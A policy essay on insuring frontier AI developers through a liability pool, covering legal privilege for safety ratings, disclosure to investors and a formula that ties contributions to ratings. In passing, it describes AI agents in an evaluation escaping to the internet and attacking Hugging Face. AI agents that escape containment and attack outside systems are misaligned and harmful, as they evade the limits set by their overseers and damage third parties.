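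INPO's plant evaluations were less secret in its early years. In its response to a FOIA request, NRC (2020) lists more than a dozen evaluations from 1981 to 1983 that are in the NRC's public library. They include a 39-page report on the Hatch plant in Georgia and a 52-page report on Browns Ferry in Alabama. Most predate INPO's overall assessments, so they probably contain no grade.

States have their own public-records laws. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempts the reports from public-records requests. The law does not create a privilege, so the injured patients could still demand the developer's own copy.

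### A weak privilege for self-criticism

Some American courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis", meaning an organisation's candid review of its own failings. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), a suit over the death of a patient, Frank Bredice, in 1966. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings about the death. A federal trial court in Washington refused, reasoning that doctors would stop criticising each other's work constructively if their comments could be used in a malpractice suit. A plaintiff with an exceptional need could still overcome the privilege.

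A private accreditation body required the hospital to hold the meetings, and a hospital could lose professional standing without the body's approval. In this respect, companies would be in a similar position if their liability pool required them to undergo peer evaluations.

Twenty years later, the Supreme Court considered a different kind of peer review in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor, who then complained of discrimination. The commission, which investigates such complaints, demanded the confidential assessments of her work and that of five male colleagues. All nine justices ruled that the university had to hand them over. They thought that any "smoking gun" of discrimination was likely to be in those files, and that Congress should decide whether such assessments deserved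 a privilege.

The justices also doubted that disclosure would make evaluators much less candid. Some might hold back, but others might support their criticisms with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. A safety rater might welcome that change, since a plant can act on a specific example more easily than on a general complaint about its culture.

According to Olinsky (2007), many lower courts have treated this decision as a reason not to apply the privilege for self-critical analysis. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply it to routine safety reviews. Kevin Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, had slipped on the deck and badly injured his back, allegedly because of oil from a leaking mooring-line fitting. The company released only heavily edited excerpts from the minutes of four ship safety committee meetings, and Dowling lost at trial. The appeals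 court ordered the company to produce the minutes and granted Dowling a new trial.

As *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992) sets out, courts that recognise the privilege generally require four things:

- The information comes from a critical self-analysis by the party that wants to protect it.
- The public has a strong interest in the free flow of such information.
- Discovery would reduce that flow.
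- The author expected the document to remain confidential, and it has.

The judges thought companies would go on reviewing safety even if plaintiffs could read the results, because they want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Carmakers, for example, kept testing their cars after an internal memo about the cost of safety exposed Ford to large punitive damages.

This argument is less persuasive for peer ratings. A company cannot run safely without reviewing its own work, but it can refuse to let a competitor's engineers in, or show them as little as possible. But a report by outsiders is not obviously self-analysis, so it might fail the first requirement. At least one court has been flexible about this. Olinsky reports that in 2006 a federal magistrate judge in New Jersey protected a report in which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had helped a drug company follow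 government marketing rules.

Before 2019, information that a company gave the government voluntarily was easier to protect under FOIA than information it was required to provide. In a lawsuit, however, a company has a better claim to privilege if the government required it to write the assessment, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that it may be unfair to make a company supply the evidence against itself.

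An investigation after an accident also has a better chance of protection than a routine review before one. *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, by Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises companies, describes a case in which a court protected the analysis and recommendations in a report on an accident at the railway company Amtrak. This distinction helps the injured patients, because the rating from a year before the accident is the kind of document that courts are least willing to protect, and it is also the best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

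State law may leave the developer with even less protection. Most negligence claims arise under state law, and federal courts generally apply state privilege rules to such claims. Many frontier AI developers have their headquarters in California. An appeals court there ruled in 1996 that judges could not create a privilege for self-critical analysis because state law reserves that power for the legislature.

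California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a peer rater had warned a company in OpenAI's position beforehand, the warning would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Even in a court that recognised the privilege, the company might have trouble withholding the warning from a government, because at least one federal appeals court has refused to apply the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents.

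### What Congress did for hospitals and airlines

Congress can create protections that courts will not. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and other healthcare providers can report mistakes to "patient safety organisations", which analyse them and recommend improvements. Airlines have voluntary programmes in which pilots and mechanics report their own errors, usually without punishment, and a separate federal law limits what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can disclose from these reports.

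| | Patient safety | Aviation safety |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Reports prepared for a patient safety organisation, and the analysis of them | Safety information that people give the FAA voluntarily |
| Main protection | A privilege in lawsuits, and an exemption from FOIA | The FAA must withhold the information if its release would discourage people from reporting |
| What plaintiffs can still get | Medical records, other original records, and facts from other sources | The airline's own copies, unless a court recognises a privilege |

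The hospital law is much stronger in court, though it does not let providers hide ordinary records by sending them to a safety organisation. IHA, the Illinois hospital association, describes a discrimination suit against the pharmacy chain CVS in which the court considered the limits of the privilege. The company's deliberations and analysis could be privileged, but the judge ordered it to produce all the video its store cameras had recorded in the regular course of business. It also had to produce the facts and documents it had analysed, unless they were privileged for some other reason. An AI developer under a similar law could protect a discussion of why an agent escaped, but probably not the logs of the escape.

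Federal judges have disagreed about whether airline employees' safety reports are privileged. In 1997 one judge recognised a limited privilege in lawsuits over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 another refused to do so after a crash in Lexington, Kentucky. An airline employee who reports a mistake therefore cannot be sure that the report will stay out of court, even though the FAA keeps its own copy secret.

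If Congress wanted to protect AI safety ratings, the hospital law would be the better model. But patient safety organisations exist to help providers learn from mistakes, not to set insurance prices. Legislators may be less willing to shield a document from accident victims if companies also use it to get cheaper insurance.

### When a rating sets a price

A pool must see a rating, or at least the resulting modifier, to use it, and sharing a document can weaken a claim to privilege. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company that shows a regulator a document covered by lawyer–client privilege can't then withhold it from private plaintiffs. The privilege for self-critical analysis applies only if the document has stayed confidential, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer waived the privilege by sending the report to an insurer.

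The developer might reply that the insurer had promised secrecy and needed the report to prevent accidents. This might succeed, but *Bredice* gives it little support. The court there also protected the hospital's reports to its malpractice insurer, but only because the hospital had sent them after the suit began, to help its lawyers prepare. A rating sent to a pool every year to set a price is an ordinary business document.

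The patient safety law lets hospitals and other providers share protected material for certain purposes without waiving the privilege. Congress could do the same for AI ratings shared with pools and reinsurers. Otherwise, plaintiffs could subpoena the ratings from any insurer that received a copy.

A developer's contribution can also reveal its grade. Anyone who knows the developer's bill and base contribution can work out its modifier. If the pool publishes the modifier for each grade, they can work out the grade too.

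Members who share a fixed total can learn about each other's ratings from their own bills. In the earlier example of five equal developers that owe $500 million between them, A pays $100 million when every modifier is 1. If A's modifier stays at 1 but its bill falls to $92.6 million, A can work out that the five modifiers add up to 500/92.6, or about 5.4, so the other four have risen by about 0.4 in total. If A's engineers had just found serious problems at B, they could easily guess that B's rating had got worse.

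The pool could make this harder by averaging ratings over several years, or by combining the modifier with other charges in a single bill. But averaging would delay the reward for getting safer. With either method, a court could still order the pool to explain how it calculated the bill.

Plaintiffs may learn the modifier without asking for it. Federal court rules require defendants to disclose any insurance agreement that might pay for the judgment, usually near the start of a case. If the policy stated a modifier of 1.3, the patients' lawyers would know that the rater had rated the developer poorly. A judge might still keep this from the jury, because the rules allow discovery of material not admissible at trial.

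Linking ratings to premiums does strengthen one argument for withholding them under FOIA. The relevant exemption covers only commercial or financial information, and a rating that determines a company's insurance bill is more clearly commercial than one used only for safety advice.

### What investors must know

Public companies must tell investors about significant risks, and must not omit facts if doing so would make their other statements misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. US securities law does not require companies to disclose every material fact as soon as they learn it, so a company would not always have to disclose a poor rating.

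The higher contribution may be too small to matter to investors. If a rating of 4 raised a developer's contribution from $100 million to $140 million, the extra $40 million would be 0.2 percent of $20 billion in annual sales. The reason for the rating could matter far more, especially if the rater had found a danger that might delay a new model or cause a huge loss.

The company's earlier statements to investors also matter. If it advertised strong safeguards in its share-sale documents while holding a 4, investors could argue that it misled them by leaving out the rating. A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims against Google's owner, Alphabet, which had already discovered a security failure when it described such failures as something that might happen. A developer would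 face a similar problem if it warned that a poor rating "could" increase its insurance costs when it had already received one.

AI developers are beginning to discuss this sort of risk in public filings. Anthropic, for example, has warned about insurers' capacity. A pool could ask its members to use agreed wording about their ratings, but no contract can excuse them from disclosing what securities law requires.

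### Protecting opinions but not facts

The main objection to a privilege is that it could keep victims from learning what a company knew. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that safety reviews can reveal whether a company recognised a danger, whom it told to fix the problem, and whether it usually fixed such problems quickly. Plaintiffs may need this information even more if they seek punitive damages, which often require proof of malice, or claim that a manufacturer hid a product's risks.

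There is also little evidence that secrecy improves safety. The court in *Bredice* based its prediction that doctors would stop speaking freely on legal arguments and one doctor's testimony. The judges in *Dowling* had no better evidence when they predicted that companies would continue their reviews.

Some courts have compromised by protecting the opinions in a safety report but not the facts. The trial judge in *Dowling* tried something similar. The company had to answer questions about objective evidence of the leak, but Dowling could not ask how the safety committee worked or deliberated. The results were poor. Even before the judge clarified the rule, the captain and chief mate had relied on an earlier order to avoid saying who knew what about the leak.

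A better compromise would treat the delivery of a warning as a fact that the developer must disclose. The injured patients would learn that evaluators had seen agents reach the internet in three tests, when the rater told the developer's executives, and what the executives did about it. The developer could withhold the grade, the evaluators' recommendations and their opinion that its managers were complacent. The patients would lose some persuasive evidence but could still prove that the developer knew about the danger. A judge could read any disputed passages in private.

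This rule might encourage vague reports. Evaluators who wanted to spare a company embarrassment could write that its "testing culture needs attention" instead of describing the three tests. To prevent this, the pool could accept a rating only if the report listed the evidence behind it, but evaluators would then be recording the facts that plaintiffs could use.

The developer could also undermine its own protection by citing a good rating in court to prove that it had been careful. A judge would then probably let the patients see the rest of the report. This would be a particular problem under the early version of SB 813, because a developer could hardly use its certificate as a defence while hiding the criticisms that came with it.

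A pool could avoid much of the conflict by paying victims without requiring proof of fault. The Price-Anderson Act has a limited rule of this kind. If the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", it can make the companies involved give up the defence that they were not negligent. Under a similar rule, the patients would need to prove only that the agent caused their injuries, and the rating would matter much less to their compensation. The NRC did not make that declaration after Three Mile Island, so an AI pool would need to define in advance which accidents qualified. Regulators and investors would still have reasons to demand the report.

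## A contribution formula for an AI liability pool

Whether or not a court can obtain a rating, a pool has to decide how much the rating should affect a developer's contribution. Writers on AI insurance mostly agree that safer developers should pay less, but few explain how to calculate the difference or what to do when the rating might be wrong.

### The proposals

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes a law requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer could not exclude the named risks, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse such large policies and hopes developers would form a mutual instead. If they did not,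 the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few hundred million dollars of AI cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. At 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of AI cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, though Trout expects a mutual to be cheaper. In an earlier paper, Trout also proposed making developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a cap.

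*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that all frontier developers pay for a catastrophe that the responsible company could not afford. Each developer's share would depend on its "riskiness", which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The proposal is modeled on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges banks for insuring their deposits. But these inputs to the formula mostly measure a developer's size. Testing its models better would not reduce a developer's share unless the formula also included a safety rating.

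Afroze proposes separate pools for finance, recruitment and healthcare, with both sellers and users of AI as members. Contributions would depend on how widely a member deploys AI and on safety practices such as bias audits and human oversight. The pools would publish their formulas so that members could see how much an improvement would reduce their contributions, and could suspend cover for poor performers. Afroze does not say how large the safety adjustment should be.

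The most explicit formula comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring businesses that use AI agents:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next two adjust it for the system's safeguards and the customer's industry. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the risk that one fault will affect many customers at once. Because there are few past claims, insurers would estimate severity partly by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail. They would estimate probability by testing how often it fails in normal use. For catastrophes caused by the developers' own models, the blueprint suggests exploring a mutual but gives no formula.

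Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to buy liability insurance and leave the safety assessment to the insurer. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would combine mandatory private insurance with a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance above the pool.

| Proposal | What would set the payment | Role of a safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trout | Risk profile and level of activity | Could affect the price or be a condition of cover |
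| Friedman | Computing power, model size and AI revenue | None in the suggested formula |
| Afroze | Scale of deployment and safety practice | Lower contributions, or suspension for poor performers |
| Trout and colleagues | Expected loss, adjusted for safeguards and sector | Test results and audits feed into the price |
| Weil | Training compute, evaluations and scope of deployment | The insurer's own assessment affects the price |

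Some of these writers have a commercial interest in the idea. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund the 2025 article, but it develops the standards, audits and risk models that AI insurers would need, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. The blueprint's 37 authors include employees of AIUC, several insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, but a pool that hired AIUC to set prices and METR to rate developers would rely on two organisations with a director in common.

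### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will reward safety at all. Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, although officials and insurers had hoped that lower premiums for well-protected companies would spread good security. Insurers relied on questionnaires that could not distinguish a company that required a second login check everywhere from one that had forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. Customers learned that better security would not cut their premiums.

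Schwarcz and Wolff's later essay, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), describes two further obstacles. Customers and brokers pressed insurers to keep their assessments light, and an insurer that refused could lose business. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in court. This made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts agree even less about how to make it safe.

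Trout replied in January 2026 that even crude premiums can help. A premium that rises with a company's size doesn't reflect its precautions, but it makes expanding a risky activity more expensive. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards, and they can test AI systems cheaply instead of waiting for losses. Cyber insurers now scan some customers' systems continuously.

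The argument about expansion is right in principle, but the effect could be tiny. If a pool charged 0.5 percent of sales, a developer would pay $5 million on an extra $1 billion of sales, which would hardly discourage it from expanding.

The blueprint offers some evidence that cyber insurers reduce losses. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses grew by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with. The blueprint also notes that the best quarter of large cyber insurers had much lower losses, relative to premiums, than the market as a whole, but the comparison ranks insurers by that same measure, so luck alone would produce a gap.

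Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about insurers that compete for customers. A mutual that covered every frontier developer would not lose business by inspecting them thoroughly, although its members might still vote for lighter inspections. Their criticism also matters for the formula, because every modifier should be 1 if the pool cannot tell careful developers from careless ones.

### Exposure and the base rate

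A simple formula for a pool of developers has three parts:

Contribution = exposure × base rate × modifier

Exposure measures how much opportunity a developer has to cause harm. The base rate is the money the pool needs divided by its members' total exposure. Suppose the pool measures exposure by annual AI sales and needs $500 million a year. If it has five members with $20 billion each in sales, the base rate is 0.5 percent and each member's base contribution is $100 million.

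Sales are easy to audit, but there are several other ways to measure exposure.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Roughly how powerful a model is | Better methods that need less computing power |
| AI revenue | How much the developer sells | Internal use and free products |
| Usage, such as the amount of text processed | How often a model could cause harm | How much damage each use could do |
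| Capability tests | How much damage a model could do | Abilities that nobody tested |

Trout and colleagues prefer to base contributions on usage rather than revenue, because a company that occasionally summarises documents poses less risk than one that runs many autonomous agents. For frontier developers, the usage measure also has to include internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an evaluation, so they served no customers and earned no revenue.

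A reasonable basis for contributions would be the computing power a developer uses to run its models, both for customers and internally, with a higher weight for more dangerous models. For example, computing power might count double if it runs a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The pool should count safety tests at a reduced rate to avoid discouraging them, but only if inspectors have confirmed that the test environment is isolated.

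Keeping capability in the exposure term also lets the modifier reflect only safety practice. If a company's risk was low mainly because its models had limited abilities, as METR found at Anthropic, its low exposure would reduce its contribution. That contribution would rise when the company built a more capable model, even if its safety rating stayed the same.

A developer cannot know in advance how much computing power it will use. Weil points to workers' compensation insurance, where employers pay according to their estimated payroll and settle the difference at the end of the year. A pool could charge developers for estimated computing power in the same way.

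### How far to trust a rating

The modifier should depend on how much the rating tells the pool about risk. Actuaries face a similar problem when a customer has only a few years of claims. They take a weighted average of the customer's own record and the average for similar customers, and give the customer's record more weight as evidence accumulates. They call this credibility weighting, and the weight, Z, ranges from 0 to 1. For a safety rating, the formula is:

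Modifier = Z × rated value + (1 − Z) × 1

The rated value is the modifier that the pool would use if it trusted the rating completely. The 1 stands for an average developer. Suppose two developers each have a base contribution of $100 million. One has a bad rating worth 1.4 and the other a good rating worth 0.8. If Z is 0.3, their modifiers are:

Bad developer: 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.12

Good developer: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.94

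They pay $112 million and $94 million, a gap of $18 million.

| Z | Bad developer pays | Good developer pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| 0.3 | $112m | $94m | $18m |
| 0.7 | $128m | $86m | $42m |
| 1 | $140m | $80m | $60m |

If the pool gave the ratings full weight, the good developer would pay 43 percent less than the bad one. That is close to the largest difference in nuclear insurance, which Trout and colleagues put at about 40 percent. With Z at 0.3, the good developer pays only 16 percent less.

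Ideally, the pool would calculate Z from losses. If developers with a rated value of 1.4 had losses 12 percent above average, the right Z would be 0.3, because 12 is 30 percent of 40. With so few developers and accidents, the pool will have to estimate Z less directly for many years.

One way to set Z is to multiply two numbers. The first is how consistently independent teams rate the same developers. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.6, about 60 percent of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between developers and the rest is noise. The second is how strongly those differences affect risk. If a developer whose practice is 40 percent worse than average is only 20 percent more likely to cause a loss, the second number is 0.5. Z is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

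The pool can measure the first number within a few years by sending second teams to repeat inspections. The second number is mostly a matter of judgment until there are enough incidents to test it. More inspections cannot make up for this. Averaging the ratings of two independent teams would raise the first number from 0.6 to 0.75, and Z to about 0.38. But even a perfectly consistent rating would have a Z of only 0.5 in this example, because half of what it measures has no effect on risk.

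A low Z makes cheating less profitable. A developer that got an undeserved good rating instead of an average one would save $6 million, compared with $20 million if the pool trusted the rating completely. But if the rating is more accurate than the pool assumes, careful developers pay too much and careless ones too little. The pool should therefore publish its reasons for choosing Z and review it on a fixed schedule, so that members cannot lobby to change it after a bad rating.

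Credibility weighting does not guarantee that the pool collects enough money. The two developers in the example together pay $206 million, while two good developers would pay $188 million. The pool should absorb the difference from its reserves and correct the base rate the following year. Adjusting everyone's bill immediately to reach a fixed total would bring back the incentive to mark down rivals.

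### What $18 million can buy

As a rough guide to what developers spend on safety, Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average. That is about 11 times the gap between the bad and the good developer's contributions. The plan covers only evaluation, so the gap would be an even smaller share of a developer's whole safety budget.

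The gap also looks small compared with the cost of delaying a release. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $18 million in about eight hours. If releasing a model a month late cost it 1 percent of annual sales, or $200 million, then $18 million would cover less than three days of delay. Delay could cost more than that if, as Trout argues, developers are in a winner-take-most race for a market that could soon be worth trillions of dollars.

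The saving on contributions can still cover the cost of cheap improvements. A developer might repair its monitoring software or hire a few more security engineers for much less than the $18 million a year it would save. Its safety staff can also use the saving to make their case to the finance department. But the saving would not cover the safety test in the earlier example, which cost each developer $40 million a year. For a developer that the test would move from the bad rating to the good one, the saving would cover that cost only if Z were at least 0.67.

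The modifier creates a stronger incentive if it also applies to the retrospective assessment. Suppose each developer can owe $2.5 billion after a catastrophe at any member of the pool. With modifiers of 1.12 and 0.94, the bad developer would owe $2.8 billion and the good one $2.35 billion. At a 5 percent annual chance of such a catastrophe, the $450 million difference is worth an average of $22.5 million a year. Adding the annual saving brings the total to $40.5 million, just enough to pay for the test. Executives may care less about a possible future bill than about one due this year, so the actual incentive would probably be weaker. Even so, a pool that left its retrospective assessments equal, as the nuclear industry does, would lose more than half the incentive in this example.

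### When price is not enough

A developer that ignores an $18 million difference might respond to the loss of its cover. Allen cites an April 2026 report that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, and argues that many businesses cannot in practice carry on activities they cannot insure. But frontier developers depend less on insurance. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captive insurers, and, as Weil points out, a developer has little reason to buy cover for damage it could never afford to pay for.

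Deciding who is eligible for cover gives a pool power over developers only if the law requires them to have cover. Trout's mandate would require it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests a similar rule for catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and can lose it if a defined disaster happens. Regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

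Once cover is compulsory, losing it could shut a developer down, so the pool should not make cover depend on a rating to which it gives a weight of only 0.3. It should set only a few conditions for cover, all of which inspectors can check without judging the company's culture. These could include isolating dangerous tests from the internet, keeping complete logs of what agents do, reporting serious incidents and giving the rater access. Trout suggests requiring particular defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

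A developer that broke a condition should first get a deadline to fix the problem. If it missed the deadline, the pool could withdraw permission for the activity concerned, such as running agents with internet access. The pool could withdraw all cover only if the developer continued the activity anyway. Throughout, the pool should pay victims and recover the money from the developer, much as Afroze proposes for members whose negligence causes a loss. Clear conditions would also reduce the antitrust risk. According to Trout, federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival developer.

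Weil expects premiums not to reflect the risk of the largest disasters, because these would cost far more than the insurer could pay. A regulator should therefore make decisions such as whether a developer may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of what the pool charges.

A regulator could use the rating, mainly to decide which developers to inspect more closely. An undeservedly bad rating would then lead to an extra inspection, which does little harm and may reveal the error. Excusing developers from inspection because of good ratings is riskier, since an undeserved rating might go unnoticed until an accident. Regulators should not relax requirements for highly rated developers until the ratings have a much better record.

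### Who should do the rating

Weil objects to proposals that let developers choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil would have insurers do the auditing, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

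A mutual weakens this argument because the developers would own the insurer. The pool should therefore pay a separate rater whose permanent staff decide the ratings. Trout also suggests using engineers on loan from the developers, and these engineers could help collect the evidence. Outside reinsurers should be able to order a second inspection if they doubt a rating.

### Which rating applies after an accident

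The pool should calculate retrospective assessments from the ratings in force when the accident began. Otherwise developers could wait for an accident and then improve their ratings before the bill arrived. The rater would also face heavy pressure, since in the earlier example the difference between a good and a bad rating would be worth $450 million. Knowing which developer had the accident would also make its weaknesses seem more obvious to evaluators than they were before.

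For harm that builds up slowly, the pool could average the ratings over the whole period. If an investigation shows that a developer hid evidence from the rater, the pool should recalculate what the developer owes as if the rater had seen that evidence. Otherwise, ratings issued after the accident should affect only future contributions.

Friedman would make the developer at fault use up its own money before the other members pay, but recognises that this could bankrupt a company whose safety work the industry needs. One alternative is to treat the other members' payments as a loan that the developer must repay. A pool should adopt some version of this, because a modifier of 1.12 is far too small a penalty for causing a catastrophe.

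### Appeals and re-inspection

A developer should be able to appeal to a panel whose members work for neither the developers nor the rater. The panel should check whether the facts are right and whether the rater followed its own standard, rather than repeat the whole evaluation. It should be able to make the rating worse as well as better, so that developers don't appeal every time. The developer should pay the disputed amount in the meantime and get it back with interest if it wins. Fixing a weakness after the inspection is not grounds for an appeal, because the rating was right at the time.

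Such a developer should ask for a re-inspection instead. The blueprint suggests two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems, and lets companies that fix them keep their terms. This encourages quick repairs, but a developer might leave weaknesses alone until an auditor found them. The pool should lower the contribution only from the date of a successful re-inspection, and charge the developer for the visit. If the bad developer in the example earned the good rating halfway through the year, it would pay $56 million for the first half and $47 million for the second, or $103 million in all.

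The rater should also make unannounced visits to check that repairs last. The blueprint recommends repeating technical tests about every three months and auditing the whole company once a year. That schedule seems reasonable for frontier developers too, since a full audit every few months would take up much of their safety staff's time.

### When a model changes between ratings

Weil would insure the developer as a whole rather than each model. Routine updates would not affect the policy, but the developer would need a new assessment from the insurer when it began a major new training run, released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, or built a model with abilities beyond those already tested. The pool also needs to know about internal models, because a model can cause an accident before its release.

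After such a change, the old rating is weaker evidence about the developer. Suspending only good ratings until the rater has examined the new model would be better than lowering Z. A lower Z would move every modifier closer to 1 and so give the bad developer a discount for building something new. Under the suspension, the good developer's modifier would rise from 0.94 to 1, and the bad developer's would stay at 1.12.

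If the examination took three months, the good developer would pay only an extra $1.5 million, which is too little to make it delay any release. The pool should therefore make advance notice a condition of cover, early enough for the rater to run its most important tests before the developer gives the model internet access or releases it.

Models with downloadable weights need a separate charge. The developer cannot count how often people use them, so the usual measure of exposure would be close to zero, even though the developer can no longer remove dangerous copies or repair their safeguards. The pool could instead collect a single contribution at release, based on the model's capabilities and the harm it might do over several years.
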